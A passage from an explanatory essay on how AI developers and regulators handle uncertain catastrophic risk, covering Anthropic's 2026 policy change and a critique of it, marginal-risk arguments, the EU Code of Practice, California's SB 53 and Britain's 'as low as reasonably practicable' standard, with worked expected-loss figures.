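Both companies still released their models. These cases show that developers will accept extra burdens because of an unresolved doubt, but they do not show that a developer would withhold a valuable model that lacked an adequate safeguard.

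### The 2026 change in Anthropic's policy

In 2026, Anthropic replaced its system of safety levels with a requirement for a strong argument that risks are acceptable. According to thezvi, the new policy keeps ASL-3 protections for essentially all its models. The company no longer tests whether its models can act autonomously, because it assumes they can. This avoids a dispute about whether tests have underestimated the capability, but the assumption reduces risk only if the developer adds suitable safeguards.

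Thezvi mainly objects that nothing in Anthropic's policy can stop a release. Anthropic decides for itself whether its argument is strong, and thezvi thinks a company can always convince itself if the release matters enough. Under the earlier levels, Anthropic at least had to follow a rule or admit that it had broken one. The new approach lets Anthropic respond to risks that the old thresholds did not cover, but it needs an outside judge to be as binding.

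Anthropic's defence is that the world could become less safe if one developer pauses while less careful ones continue. On this argument, the benefit of deploying a model should be weighed against the risk it adds, not its total risk. In the earlier example, suppose there is a 95% chance that a rival's model would cause the same $10 billion loss anyway. Deploying then adds only $25 million in expected loss, less than the $50 million benefit.

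The argument is valid for one company if its estimate of its rivals is right. But if every company reasons this way, they may all deploy, and the public faces an expected loss of $500 million that each company counted as $25 million. Anthropic's plan to report total risk even when a model adds little to it is useful because it gives governments the figure they need to decide whether to restrain all the companies.

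### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses uncertainty most directly. Developers can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, with a safety margin that allows for weaknesses in their tests and safeguards and for later changes. They may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and they must describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

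Under the Code, the developer chooses the size of the margin. An earlier sketch of a safety case by Buhl and colleagues shows how hard that choice is. The sketch defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. If a developer is 95% confident in its safety case, the risk can stay below that threshold only if the yearly chance of such an event is below 1 in 500,000 even when the case is wrong.

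California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and they must summarise their assessments when they release new frontier models. The law sets neither an acceptable level of risk nor a safety margin. But it penalises developers that fail to follow their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. Thezvi asks whether this is why Anthropic moved many of its plans into a separate roadmap of goals that it does not treat as commitments.

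Britain generally requires employers to reduce workplace risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The regulator also treats some risks as intolerable whatever the benefits. An employer who is prosecuted has to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

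In the earlier example, this standard would clearly require the $10 million safeguards, which reduce the expected loss from $500 million to $25 million. Suppose a second set would cost $30 million and reduce the expected loss further, to $5 million. It would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, because it costs $30 million to save $20 million. The British standard might still require it, since a cost 1.5 times the benefit is probably not grossly disproportionate. A developer could not stop adding safeguards merely because it had met its own threshold, but a court would still need an estimate of how much harm the second set would prevent.
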